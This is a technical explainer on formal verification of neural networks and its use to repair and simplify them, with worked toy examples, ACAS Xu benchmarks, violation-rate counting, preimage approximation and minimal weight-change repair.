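# Repairing and simplifying neural networks with a verifier

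## Neural network verification and the answers it gives

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets using examples. Testing a network means running it on some inputs and looking at the outputs. Neural network verification tries to prove what the network does on every input in a given region. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It takes a network and a property, which is a statement that every input in a given region produces an output in a given set. It then proves the property, returns an input that violates it, or reaches a time limit without an answer.

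Researchers first built verifiers to judge finished networks, but from about 2019 some also used them to change networks, either to repair or to simplify them. Repair finds new weights for a network that violates a property, so that the property holds. Simplification removes neurons from a network that behaves well enough but is larger than necessary, while preserving its behavior. Both tasks use a verifier's intermediate results, so it helps to know how a verifier reaches its answer.

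### A network small enough to check by hand

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, work with a network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and then applies ReLU, the activation function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

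h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)
h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
y₁ = h₁ − h₂
y₂ = h₂ − h₁

For the input (3, 4), the two sums are −5 and 2, so the hidden values are (0, 2) and the outputs are (−2, 2). The network is a classifier whose label is the position of the largest output, so this input gets label 2. Larger feed-forward networks, in which values move only from the input towards the output, repeat the same step over more layers.

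A ReLU neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. The record of which neurons are active for a given input is the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, every max(0, x) is either x or 0 and the whole network collapses into one linear function. A set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region, and the toy network has four of them:

| Active neurons | Linear region | Outputs (y₁, y₂) |
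|---|---|---|
| neither | x₁ ≤ 2x₂ and 2x₁ ≤ x₂ | (0, 0) |
| h₁ only | x₁ > 2x₂ and 2x₁ ≤ x₂ | (x₁ − 2x₂, 2x₂ − x₁) |
| h₂ only | x₁ ≤ 2x₂ and 2x₁ > x₂ | (x₂ − 2x₁, 2x₁ − x₂) |
| both | x₁ > 2x₂ and 2x₁ > x₂ | (−x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) |

The input (3, 4) falls in the third row.

### The query

A verifier checks whether there is an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold, where N(x) is the network's output, P describes the region of interest, and Q describes the violation. Q is the negation of the desired property, so if no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region. Verifiers usually print this result as UNSAT, for unsatisfiable, and print SAT when they have found a violating input, called a counterexample.

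One property to check is that the toy network gives label 2 to every input whose coordinates are each within 0.5 of those of (3, 4). P is then 2.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.5 and 3.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4.5, and Q is y₁ ≥ y₂. Over this region, the first sum, x₁ − 2x₂, lies between −6.5 and −3.5, so h₁ is always inactive. The second, 2x₁ − x₂, lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so h₂ is always active. Therefore y₂ − y₁ = 2h₂, which is at least 1, so Q never holds. This short calculation proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

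If the region is widened to a distance of 1, the first neuron stays inactive, but the second sum can be anything from −1 to 5. At the corner (2, 5), the second sum is −1, both hidden neurons give zero, and the outputs tie at (0, 0). Since Q is y₁ ≥ y₂, the tie counts as a violation and (2, 5) is a counterexample. Whoever writes Q decides whether a tie should count.

The remaining outcome is a timeout, which leaves it unknown whether the property holds. Timeouts are common enough to matter. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 60,000 queries about image classifiers. A leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per query, left 2,994 of them unanswered.

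A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Two entrants in the 2026 competition deliberately give up one of these guarantees. SuperSimple, a minimal tool, searches for a counterexample, computes some bounds, and reports "unknown" if neither step gives an answer. It is therefore incomplete, and it answered 92 of a standard set of 186 aircraft collision avoidance queries. SobolBox samples the region, uses an optimiser to push the most extreme outputs further, and declares the property true if the range of outputs it has found stays clear of the violation. It is unsound because it can miss a violation between its samples. It answered 157 of the same 186 queries, and the organisers found no mistakes among them, but it made two mistakes on a benchmark of image-generating networks. An unsound tool may nearly always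 be right, but nobody can tell which of its answers are wrong, so a repair may stop at a false "holds" while the network still violates the property.

### How a complete verifier reaches its answer

Most verifiers start by computing bounds, as in the toy network example. Bounds are guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value over the region. They settle every neuron whose sum keeps one sign, so the difficulty lies in the neurons whose sum can change sign.

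The graph of a ReLU with incoming sum z and output y is a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. A verifier replaces this line with a filled-in shape that contains it, called a linear relaxation. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual construction. For bounds l < 0 < u on z, the shape lies between two edges. The upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower edge is y = αz for some α between 0 and 1 that the verifier may tune. If the bounds are l = −1 and u = 1, the upper edge is y = (z + 1)/2.

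After this replacement every constraint is linear, so if P and Q are linear too, the query becomes a linear program (LP). An LP minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers can solve it in polynomial time. Many verifiers skip the full LP and propagate the linear bounds through the network layer by layer, which is faster. The relaxation allows everything the real neuron can do and some things it can't. So if the relaxed network has no violation, neither does the real one, but a violation in the relaxed network may be one that the real network can't produce.

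Suppose the property could fail only if this neuron gave an output of 0.4 or more while z was zero or negative. The real neuron never does that, but the relaxed one allows any output up to 0.5 at z = 0, which causes a false alarm. The verifier removes it by splitting the problem into two cases. When z ≤ 0, the output y is exactly 0, and when z ≥ 0, it is exactly z. Neither case allows an output of 0.4 or more with z at or below zero, so the property holds.

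Branch and bound alternates between bounding and splitting. The search ends with a counterexample as soon as it finds a real violation in one case, and with a proof once the verifier has ruled out violations in every case. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N activation patterns, and the problem is NP-complete, so the worst case is intractable for all but tiny networks. The method works in practice because one split often determines whether many other neurons are active.

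Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with the function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(2x₁), where x₁ runs from −1 to 1, x₂ runs from 0 to 1, and an output of −0.5 or less is a violation. Suppose the verifier splits first on the second ReLU. In the inactive case, x₁ is at most zero, so x₁ − x₂ is too. Both neurons are then inactive and the output is 0, so the verifier can drop this case at once. The active case contains a counterexample, the input (0.3, 0.7), which gives an output of −0.6. If the verifier had split first on ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the inactive case would have left the sign of x₁ undetermined and required another split. Because the order matters, Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose it. The program reduced average verification time by between 6 and 56 per cent compared with fixed rules for choosing splits.

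### What the search leaves behind

For someone who wants to change a network, the yes or no at the end is often the least useful part of the run.

Counterexamples identify inputs that a repair should correct. Goldberger and colleagues correct the network on a list of faulty inputs, verify it again, and add any new counterexamples to the list. Bounds help with both repair and simplification. In repair, they give a guaranteed worst case for the output, and a method can adjust the network until that worst case satisfies the property. In simplification, they identify neurons that never switch between active and inactive. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, make such a neuron linear and then merge it into the next layer, without changing the network's outputs. They also consider neurons that do switch, which a linear function can only approximate.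 For a ReLU with input z between −1 and 1, the line z/2 + 1/4 is always within 0.25 of the true output, which is close enough for some purposes.

A network is linear on each of its linear regions, so if its outputs at a region's corners all lie in a convex target set, its outputs across the whole region do too. Repairing the infinitely many inputs in a region therefore only requires repairing its finitely many corners. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) builds a repair method on this fact. Some verifiers can also write out a proof of a "no such input" answer for a separate program to check, so a decision to delete neurons need not depend on trusting the verifier's code.

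### What counts as a good repair

Point repair makes the network behave correctly on a finite list of inputs. Region repair is stronger because it covers every input in a region, and it is normally needed to satisfy a property.

A repair must do more than fix its target, since a network that gives the same safe answer to every input would satisfy many properties. Sotoudeh and Thakur set four requirements that make a reasonable checklist for any repair method. The first, efficacy, is success on the target itself. The second, generalisation, is improvement on inputs similar to the repaired ones but not among them. The third concerns drawdown, which is the accuracy the network loses on inputs the repair was not meant to affect. The fourth concerns the resources the repair uses, mostly computing time.

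One of their experiments measured all four. A classifier of handwritten digits was right on 96.5 per cent of clean images and on 19.5 per cent of images with artificial fog. The repaired network had to give the right label to every image along 100 straight lines, each running from a clean image to its foggy version. They compared their method, which solves an LP for one layer's weights, with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on images sampled from the lines. Generalisation is in percentage points over 10,000 foggy images, and drawdown is in percentage points over the same 10,000 without fog.

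| Method | Success on the lines | Generalisation | Drawdown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, second layer | proved for all points | 42.9 | 2.4 | 10 min 56 s |
| LP, third layer | proved for all points | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18.4 s |
| Fine-tuning, larger steps | sampled points only | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3.1 s |
| Fine-tuning, smaller steps | sampled points only | 60.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 s |

In the last row, well-tuned fine-tuning generalised better than the provable method, did little damage and took under two seconds. But it gives no guarantee about the points between its samples, so which method is better depends on whether one needs the proof. Fine-tuning is also sensitive to its settings. On 50 lines, fine-tuning with the larger steps ran for half an hour and left a network that had lost 85 points of accuracy.

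A simplification, by contrast, is good if it removes many neurons and the new network remains equivalent to the original. A neuron is redundant if it can be removed, or made linear, without changing the behaviour one wants to preserve. Two networks are equivalent if they agree on every input in a region, where agreement can mean that their outputs match exactly, match within a tolerance, or lead to the same label. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues, 2019) uses the strictest standard, an exact match, and removes only neurons whose value is zero for every input.

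### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this work tests its methods on one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. It looks up the advisory in tables that take up several gigabytes, which is a lot for the computers on a small aircraft. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to approximate the tables and reported that the networks performed as well as the original tables in simulation.

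The aircraft's previous advisory and the time until it loses vertical separation from the intruder determine which of the 45 networks applies. Each network has five inputs (the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs. Unlike in the toy network, the *lowest* output determines the advisory.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, made these networks a test case for verification. They proved, for example, that some of the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. The standard 186 queries come from ten properties, four posed for all 45 networks and six for a single network each. Early verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per query, and three verifiers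 answered all 186, finding that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. The set is close to exhausted as a speed test for verifiers, but it is still useful for repair because the networks are small and their failures are known.

In operation, ACAS Xu uses certified lookup tables rather than the neural networks. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with these tables. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it calls for a turn. This need not contradict the earlier simulations, since two different advisories may both avoid a collision. But proofs about the ACAS Xu networks apply to research prototypes, and repairs improve those prototypes rather than the system in operation.

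### The verifiers in use

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has run every year since 2020 and is the best guide to which verifiers are strong. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, with networks and properties in standard file formats. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

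Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first in the main track, answering 3,164 of 3,373 queries. It combines fast bound computation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Goldberger, Gokulanathan and Lahav, with their co-authors, all ran their experiments on Marabou, an older verifier that did not compete in 2026. None of their methods depends on Marabou, so a faster verifier could replace it.

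## Measuring where and how often a property fails

A counterexample shows that a property fails somewhere, but not whether it fails at a single point or across a tenth of the region. The choice of repair depends largely on this difference. A counterexample also doesn't show whether the network is at fault, since the property itself may be wrong.

### Writing the property down

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a property by a box of inputs, with lower and upper limits for each coordinate, and a list of linear inequalities that the outputs must satisfy. Other repair methods use much the same format. If the lower and upper limits are equal, the box is a single input, so the format covers both point repair and region repair. Some properties come from failures in operation. For example, a stop sign that the network misread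 gives one input and its correct label. Others come from engineers' requirements, such as that ACAS Xu should advise "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is beyond a certain distance and below a certain speed.

A repair guarantees only these inequalities, so if one is wrong, the repaired network will provably satisfy the wrong requirement. One possible mistake is to reverse an inequality. In their ACAS Xu example, Ma and colleagues require the "clear of conflict" output to be at least as large as every other output. But in the original ACAS Xu networks, the lowest output determines the advisory, so anyone who copied the inequality without reversing it would make "clear of conflict" the network's last choice.

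A property can also be too weak. The second of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties covers a distant intruder that is much slower than one's own aircraft. It requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which only prevents that advisory from being the last choice. A network could satisfy the property and still output a hard left turn for every such intruder.

A property that is too strong does more damage. If the engineers forget the speed limit in their requirement, the region also includes distant intruders that are closing in fast. A successful repair would then force the network to report no conflict for these intruders, even if it gave the right warning before.

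Finally, two properties may conflict. Suppose one requires label 1 for every x from 0 to 2, and another requires label 2 from 1 to 3. Between 1 and 2, the first requires y₁ ≥ y₂ and the second y₂ ≥ y₁, so the network would have to produce a tie at every input in that range. If the properties also require a margin, no network can satisfy both. Such conflicts are easy to detect in advance by comparing the limits of the boxes and, if they overlap, solving an LP to see whether any output satisfies all the inequalities together. Without this check, a repair tool may search until its time limit for weights that don't exist.

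Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes repair as patching a network without invalidating the rest of its safety case. The list of properties should include those that already hold, because new weights can break them. Wurm also considers requirements that don't fit the usual format. A monotonicity requirement, such as a rule that a higher income never lowers a credit score, compares two inputs, but existing verifiers can still check it. Backdoors are harder, because a single hidden trigger has to work on all inputs. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial number of ordinary robustness queries is enough to determine whether such a trigger exists.

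### A fault in one dimension

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 10, three hidden neurons, and the property y ≥ 0:

h₁ = max(0, x − 6)
h₂ = max(0, x − 6.1)
h₃ = max(0, x − 6.2)
y = 1 − 20h₁ + 40h₂ − 20h₃

The output is 1 almost everywhere, but dips to −1 at x = 6.1. Finding the violations means solving one inequality per linear region:

| Linear region | Output y | Where y < 0 |
|---|---|---|
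| 0 to 6 | 1 | nowhere |
| 6 to 6.1 | 121 − 20x | x > 6.05 |
| 6.1 to 6.2 | 20x − 123 | x < 6.15 |
| 6.2 to 10 | 1 | nowhere |

The property fails between 6.05 and 6.15, which is 1 per cent of the region. A verifier might return the counterexample x = 6.1, but it could return the same one if the failing interval were ten times as wide.

Testing the network at every multiple of 0.25 finds nothing, because the interval where the property fails lies between the test inputs 6 and 6.25. Random inputs do better, as each has a 1 per cent chance of landing in the interval. The probability that 100 of them all miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and it takes 459 to bring this below 1 per cent. Estimating the size of the fault takes more inputs. Of 1,000 random inputs, 10 violate the property on average, but the number typically varies between 4 and 16, which gives estimates from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent.

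A property can fail even when its violating share is zero. If the three coefficients are −10, 20 and −10, the output just touches 0 at x = 6.1, so the stricter property y > 0 fails only at that point. A complete verifier finds the point, but random sampling almost certainly won't.

### Counting violations

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) calls the share of a region that violates a property its violation rate, and shows how to compute it with any complete verifier. The method runs two queries on the region, one for an input that violates the property and one for an input that satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the region is safe. If no input satisfies it, the whole region violates the property. If both kinds of input exist, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the queries on each half. Finally, it adds up the sizes of the violating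 pieces.

In the one-dimensional example, the first cut leaves the interval from 0 to 5, which is safe, and the interval from 5 to 10, which is mixed. After eight rounds, the method has examined 21 intervals. Two of them violate the property throughout and two are still mixed, and each pair has a total width of 0.078. The violation rate must therefore be between 0.78 and 1.56 per cent. Halving never lands exactly on 6.05 or 6.15, so an exact answer requires a smallest step size. Marzari and colleagues use steps of 0.01 in an example with two inputs, and count 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, or 87.7 per cent.

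With one input, the edge of the violating set consists of isolated points, so few intervals stay mixed. With five inputs, the edge is a four-dimensional surface, and the number of mixed boxes multiplies with every round. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took three to four hours. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

A fast exact method is unlikely to exist. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is believed to be harder than finding one. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that counting is already this hard for networks with a single input and layers only three neurons wide. The example above was easy because it had one hidden layer, but in deep networks the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number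 of layers.

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) presents NPAQ, an earlier tool that approximates the number of inputs that violate a property. It translates the network into a logical formula in a way that preserves the count, then estimates the number of solutions, with an error bound that holds with high probability. NPAQ only handles binarized networks, whose weights take two values. Binarizing an ordinary network generally changes which inputs violate the property, so the count for the binarized network doesn't apply to the original.

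Marzari and colleagues' own approximate method, CountingProVe, works on ordinary networks. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the region at their median along one coordinate, and keeps one side at random, repeating this until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. After s cuts, each violating input remains with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average. The method then divides this estimate by a safety factor of 2^β. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, so the result exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^−β. Taking the lowest result of t runs lowers this to 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that is 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 per cent. Applying the same method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper limit on the number of violations.

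The second ACAS Xu property fails on 34 of the 45 networks. For one of them, CountingProVe took four hours to place the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent. Random sampling is much faster. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 13,000 uniformly random inputs give an equally narrow interval with 99 per cent confidence, and a network of this size can process them in under a second.

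A verifier is more useful when the limits on the violation probability have to be certain. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that splits the input region into boxes and runs fast bound propagation on each, instead of a full verification query. The total probability of the boxes that provably violate the property is a lower limit on the violation probability. Adding the undecided boxes gives an upper limit. Further splitting narrows the gap between the limits, and the user can stop once it is small enough. On a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

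Boetius and colleagues also let the user choose how likely each input is. The violation rate equals the chance of a failure in operation only if all inputs in the region are equally likely, which is hardly true of encounters between aircraft. A fault that covers a thousandth of the region could cause failures in more than one in a thousand encounters if it lies where traffic is densest.

### Enclosing and filling the preimage

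A violation rate measures the size of a fault but not its location. The location is given by the preimage of the bad outputs, which is the set of all inputs in the region that lead to them. In the one-dimensional example, the preimage is the interval from 6.05 to 6.15. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) notes that computing a preimage exactly takes time exponential in the number of neurons, so most tools approximate it. An over-approximation, such as the interval from 6 to 6.2, contains every violation along with some harmless inputs, and everything outside it is provably safe. An under-approximation, such as the interval from 6.06 to 6.14, lies inside the preimage and so contains only violations.

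Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, use planes to enclose the preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a bad output. Their algorithm, INVPROP, takes a direction c and computes a lower bound on c·x over the preimage. The whole preimage then lies on one side of a plane, and planes from enough directions surround it. To get tight bounds, INVPROP considers only neuron values compatible with a bad output. The bounds in early layers then depend on those in later ones, so the algorithm has to go through the layers repeatedly.

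In one test, Kotha and colleagues used a small network that steered an object described by its position and speed. They looked for the starting states from which the object would hit an obstacle up to ten steps later. INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute an enclosure with 1.46 times the volume of the true set. The best earlier method took 43 seconds, and its enclosure had 4,021 times the true volume.

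Planes can only form a convex shape, so if a network has two separate faults, a single enclosure also covers everything between them. Kotha and colleagues had this problem with a classifier that should recognise unfamiliar inputs. Their enclosure of the inputs it treated as familiar had 4.39 times the true volume. When they split the region into four beforehand, the ratio fell to 1.14 and the computation took 12 seconds.

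*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) can both enclose and fill a preimage, using many polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. It first computes two linear functions, one always below the network's output and one always above it. The inputs where the lower function satisfies the output inequality form the filling, because the network must satisfy it there too. The enclosure can leave out the inputs where the upper function fails the inequality, because the network must also fail it there. PREMAP then splits the part of the region where the approximation is worst and repeats the calculation. The user can stop it at any time and still have a valid result.

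Zhang and colleagues mostly approximated the inputs that lead to a correct or chosen output. Filling that set also encloses the fault, since every violation must lie in what remains. These are their results for filling:

| Task | Method | Polytopes | Share of preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking, 2 inputs | exact | 13 | 100% | 3,175 s |
| Vehicle parking, 2 inputs | PREMAP | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
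| VCAS aircraft collision avoidance | exact | 131 | 100% | 6,363 s |
| VCAS aircraft collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Digit image, noise up to 0.09 on every pixel | PREMAP | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| Digit image, any change to an 8 × 7 corner patch | PREMAP | 954 | 21.4% | 677 s |

PREMAP proves that the property holds throughout each polytope, but it estimates the polytopes' volumes from random samples, so the coverage percentages are not proved. For a digit image with noise up to 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN stopped without an answer after 267 seconds. PREMAP took 3 seconds to produce two polytopes that covered the whole region as far as the samples could show, which is strong evidence for the property but not a proof.

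Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, added confidence intervals for the volumes. With 2,000 samples, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide. Their version, PREMAP2, also chooses better neurons to split on. They tested it on a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, with patches of up to 6 × 6 pixels that could take any colour. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 covered 90 per cent of the preimage in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the original.

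The splitting method can matter more than the version of the tool. On a control task called Dubinsrejoin, Zhang and colleagues covered 75 per cent of the preimage in about three minutes by splitting the input ranges. When Björklund and colleagues split on neurons instead on the same task, the original version covered none of the preimage in ten minutes and PREMAP2 covered 46.5 per cent. Splitting the inputs is the natural first choice for ACAS Xu, which has only five, but it becomes impractical for images, which have thousands.

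Björklund and colleagues also compared PREMAP2 with ProbSpec, a tool from Boetius and colleagues, on a network that predicts high incomes. PREMAP2 found that the network predicts a high income for 51 to 53 per cent of women and 67 to 69 per cent of men, taking about 35 seconds per group. ProbSpec ran for ten minutes and gave wider ranges, 46 to 55 per cent for women and 63 to 71 per cent for men, but its limits are certain, whereas PREMAP2's depend on samples.

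*Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) avoids approximation by changing the network. Its framework, TRIO, trains models whose structure makes the preimage exact and easy to write down. This helps when training a new model, but not when repairing an existing one.

### Listing safe and unsafe boxes

Since repair methods usually take boxes as input, a list of unsafe boxes is often more convenient than a set of polytopes. The halving method produces such a list, but slowly. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a faster method, ε-ProVe. It runs the network on n random inputs from a box. It labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property and unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each part, down to a minimum side length of ε.

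The guarantee comes from a statistical result from 1942. If n random inputs are all safe, then with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of the box is safe. For 99 per cent confidence that 99 per cent of a box is safe, n has to be 459, as in the one-dimensional example. With 100 inputs, the method would have a 37 per cent chance of labelling the entire region from 0 to 10 safe. The label would be wrong about only 1 per cent of the region, but a repair needs to find that 1 per cent.

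*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses random forests (collections of randomised decision trees) to propose boxes, then refines the boxes with further samples. The guarantees are again statistical, and cover how pure the boxes are and how much of the preimage they capture. With either method, it makes sense to find the boxes by sampling and then run a sound verifier on each one that matters.

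### Choosing between point repair, region repair and retraining

Point repair suits failures that one can only list one by one, such as misclassified photographs that no simple region describes. It is also the fallback when the input has too many coordinates for any tool to map a useful share of the preimage, as with the 8 × 7 patch above.

Region repair is the better choice when the fault fills a few compact boxes or polytopes. In the one-dimensional example, only the interval from 6 to 6.2 needs repair, because the rest of the region is already provably safe. The new weights could make the rest unsafe, so the final verification still has to cover everything from 0 to 10. Preimages can also guide the repair itself, as in Ma and colleagues' method, ProRepair.

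Retraining makes more sense than repair when violations fill much of the region or are scattered over hundreds of pieces. A small change to the weights is then unlikely to be enough, and a region repair would have to deal with every piece. There is no agreed threshold for when to retrain. If the violation rate is close to 100 per cent, it is worth checking the property for mistakes before retraining. If one inequality in the property is reversed, a network that is correct on 98 per cent of the region appears to fail on 98 per cent of it.

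## Finding the smallest weight change that corrects chosen inputs

In point repair, many sets of weights would correct the listed inputs, but most of them would make the network perform badly on other inputs. Goldberger and colleagues look for the set closest to the original weights. They argue that a small change is less likely to harm the network's performance on inputs it already handles well.

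The minimal modification problem is to find the smallest weight change that gives every listed input an acceptable output, while keeping the same neurons and connections. The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single weight, and the sum norm is the total of all the changes, ignoring their signs. If six weights change by 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the size is 1 under the maximum norm and 4 under the sum norm.

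### Fixing the input and searching for the weights

An ordinary verification query fixes the weights and searches for an input. Goldberger and colleagues fix the input and search for the weights. The toy network gives label 2 to the input (3, 4), so suppose that label 1 is the correct answer. Let a, b, c and d be changes to the four weights in the first layer. The hidden neurons then compute

h₁ = max(0, 3(1 + a) + 4(−2 + b)) = max(0, 3a + 4b − 5)
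h₂ = max(0, 3(2 + c) + 4(−1 + d)) = max(0, 3c + 4d + 2)

The inputs 3 and 4 become weights, and the weight changes a, b, c and d become inputs. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with four inputs, so a verifier can search it. P limits each change to between −δ and δ, and Q is the desired outcome, y₁ ≥ y₂. If the verifier finds an input that satisfies both P and Q, that input is a repair. If it reports UNSAT, changing each of this layer's weights by at most δ cannot produce the desired outcome.

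The same construction works for a later layer. The layers before it are unchanged, so they turn the fixed input into fixed hidden values, which replace 3 and 4. For several inputs, Goldberger and colleagues make one copy of the network per input, and all the copies share the same unknowns. The query therefore grows with the number of inputs, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the query.

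Each query only determines whether a repair of a given size δ exists, so finding the minimum requires a binary search over δ. For the first layer of the toy network, a repair exists for δ = 1 and δ = 0.5 but not for δ = 0.25, so the minimum is between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten more queries narrow this range to a width of less than 0.00025. The verifier must be sound and complete for the result to be minimal. If it times out on the smaller sizes, the last repair it found is still valid, but a smaller one may exist.

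The construction fails when two layers change at once. If e is the change to an output weight, y₁ contains the term (1 + e) · max(0, 3a + 4b − 5), which multiplies e by a and b. An ordinary query only multiplies unknowns by constants. Wurm shows that even for networks of purely linear neurons, where an ordinary query takes polynomial time, unknown weights make the problem as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Looking only for tiny repairs, by restricting each weight to a very narrow range, doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

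### Two repairs of the toy network

The output layer is the easiest to repair because no ReLU comes after it. For the input (3, 4), the hidden values are 0 and 2. The weights on the first hidden neuron therefore have no effect. If p and q are the changes to the two weights on the second, the outputs are

y₁ = 2(−1 + p)
y₂ = 2(1 + q)

and y₁ ≥ y₂ requires p − q ≥ 2. Under the maximum norm, this is an LP: minimise M, where every change lies between −M and M. The smallest M is 1, with p = 1 and q = −1, and both weights become 0.

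A change to the first layer can be much smaller. If only that layer changes, y₁ ≥ y₂ holds exactly when h₁ ≥ h₂. Changing each weight by at most δ can lower the sum entering h₂ from 2 to 2 − 7δ, which reaches zero at δ = 2/7, or about 0.29. For smaller δ, h₂ stays positive and h₁ stays at zero, so no change to this layer is a repair.

Both repairs end in a tie, with outputs (0, 0), because the query only required y₁ ≥ y₂. For label 1 to win, the query must include a margin. If y₁ must exceed y₂ by 0.1, the smallest change to the output layer rises from 1 to 1.025. The smallest change to the first layer rises from 0.29 to 0.72, because switching off h₂ is no longer enough. The repair must also switch on h₁, whose sum starts at −5.

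Repairing the output layer corrects one input but has a serious side effect. With both weights on h₂ at zero, the outputs are y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = −h₁. Since h₁ is never negative, the network no longer scores label 2 above label 1 on any input. Before the repair, it gave label 2 to (4, 4), for example, with outputs −4 and 4. The repair with a margin has the same side effect.

With the repair of size 2/7, (4, 4) keeps label 2. With the margin, the outcome depends on which minimal repair the solver returns. Every minimal repair raises both weights into h₁ by 0.72, but minimal repairs can differ in how they switch off h₂. Lowering both weights into h₂ by 2/7 changes the label of (4, 4) to 1, while lowering only the weight on x₂, by 0.5, keeps it at 2. Both repairs have the same size under the maximum norm, so minimizing size does not favor the less damaging one.

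### Removing watermarks from a digit classifier

Goldberger and colleagues tested the method on watermarks, which are secret inputs that a developer trains a network to label in an unexpected way. If a suspected copy gives the same labels, the developer can claim ownership. A set of watermarks is δ-resilient if no weight change of size δ or less alters any of their labels. The smallest change that alters a label therefore measures how resilient a watermark is.

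The network, which classified handwritten digits, had one hidden layer of 150 neurons and 100 watermarks. Goldberger and colleagues changed only the 1,500 weights of the output layer. They first altered each watermark's label separately, then several at once, and measured accuracy on ordinary digits. The table gives the average accuracy, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Watermarks altered | Accuracy, maximum norm | Accuracy, sum norm |
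|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% (86–88%) | 94% (56–97%) |
| 2 | 79% (76–88%) | 90% (56–97%) |
| 5 | 59% (47–80%) | 86% (51–97%) |
| 25 | 9% (0.3–41%) | not tested |
| 100 | 5% | not tested |

The maximum norm measures only the largest change to any weight, so changing all 1,500 weights by the same amount counts no more than changing one. In the example that Goldberger and colleagues plot, nearly every weight changed, by up to 0.32. The sum norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and in the same example the solver changed a single weight by 35.3. Spreading the change does moderate damage every time, while concentrating it usually does little but occasionally changes a weight that many ordinary digits depend on for correct classification.

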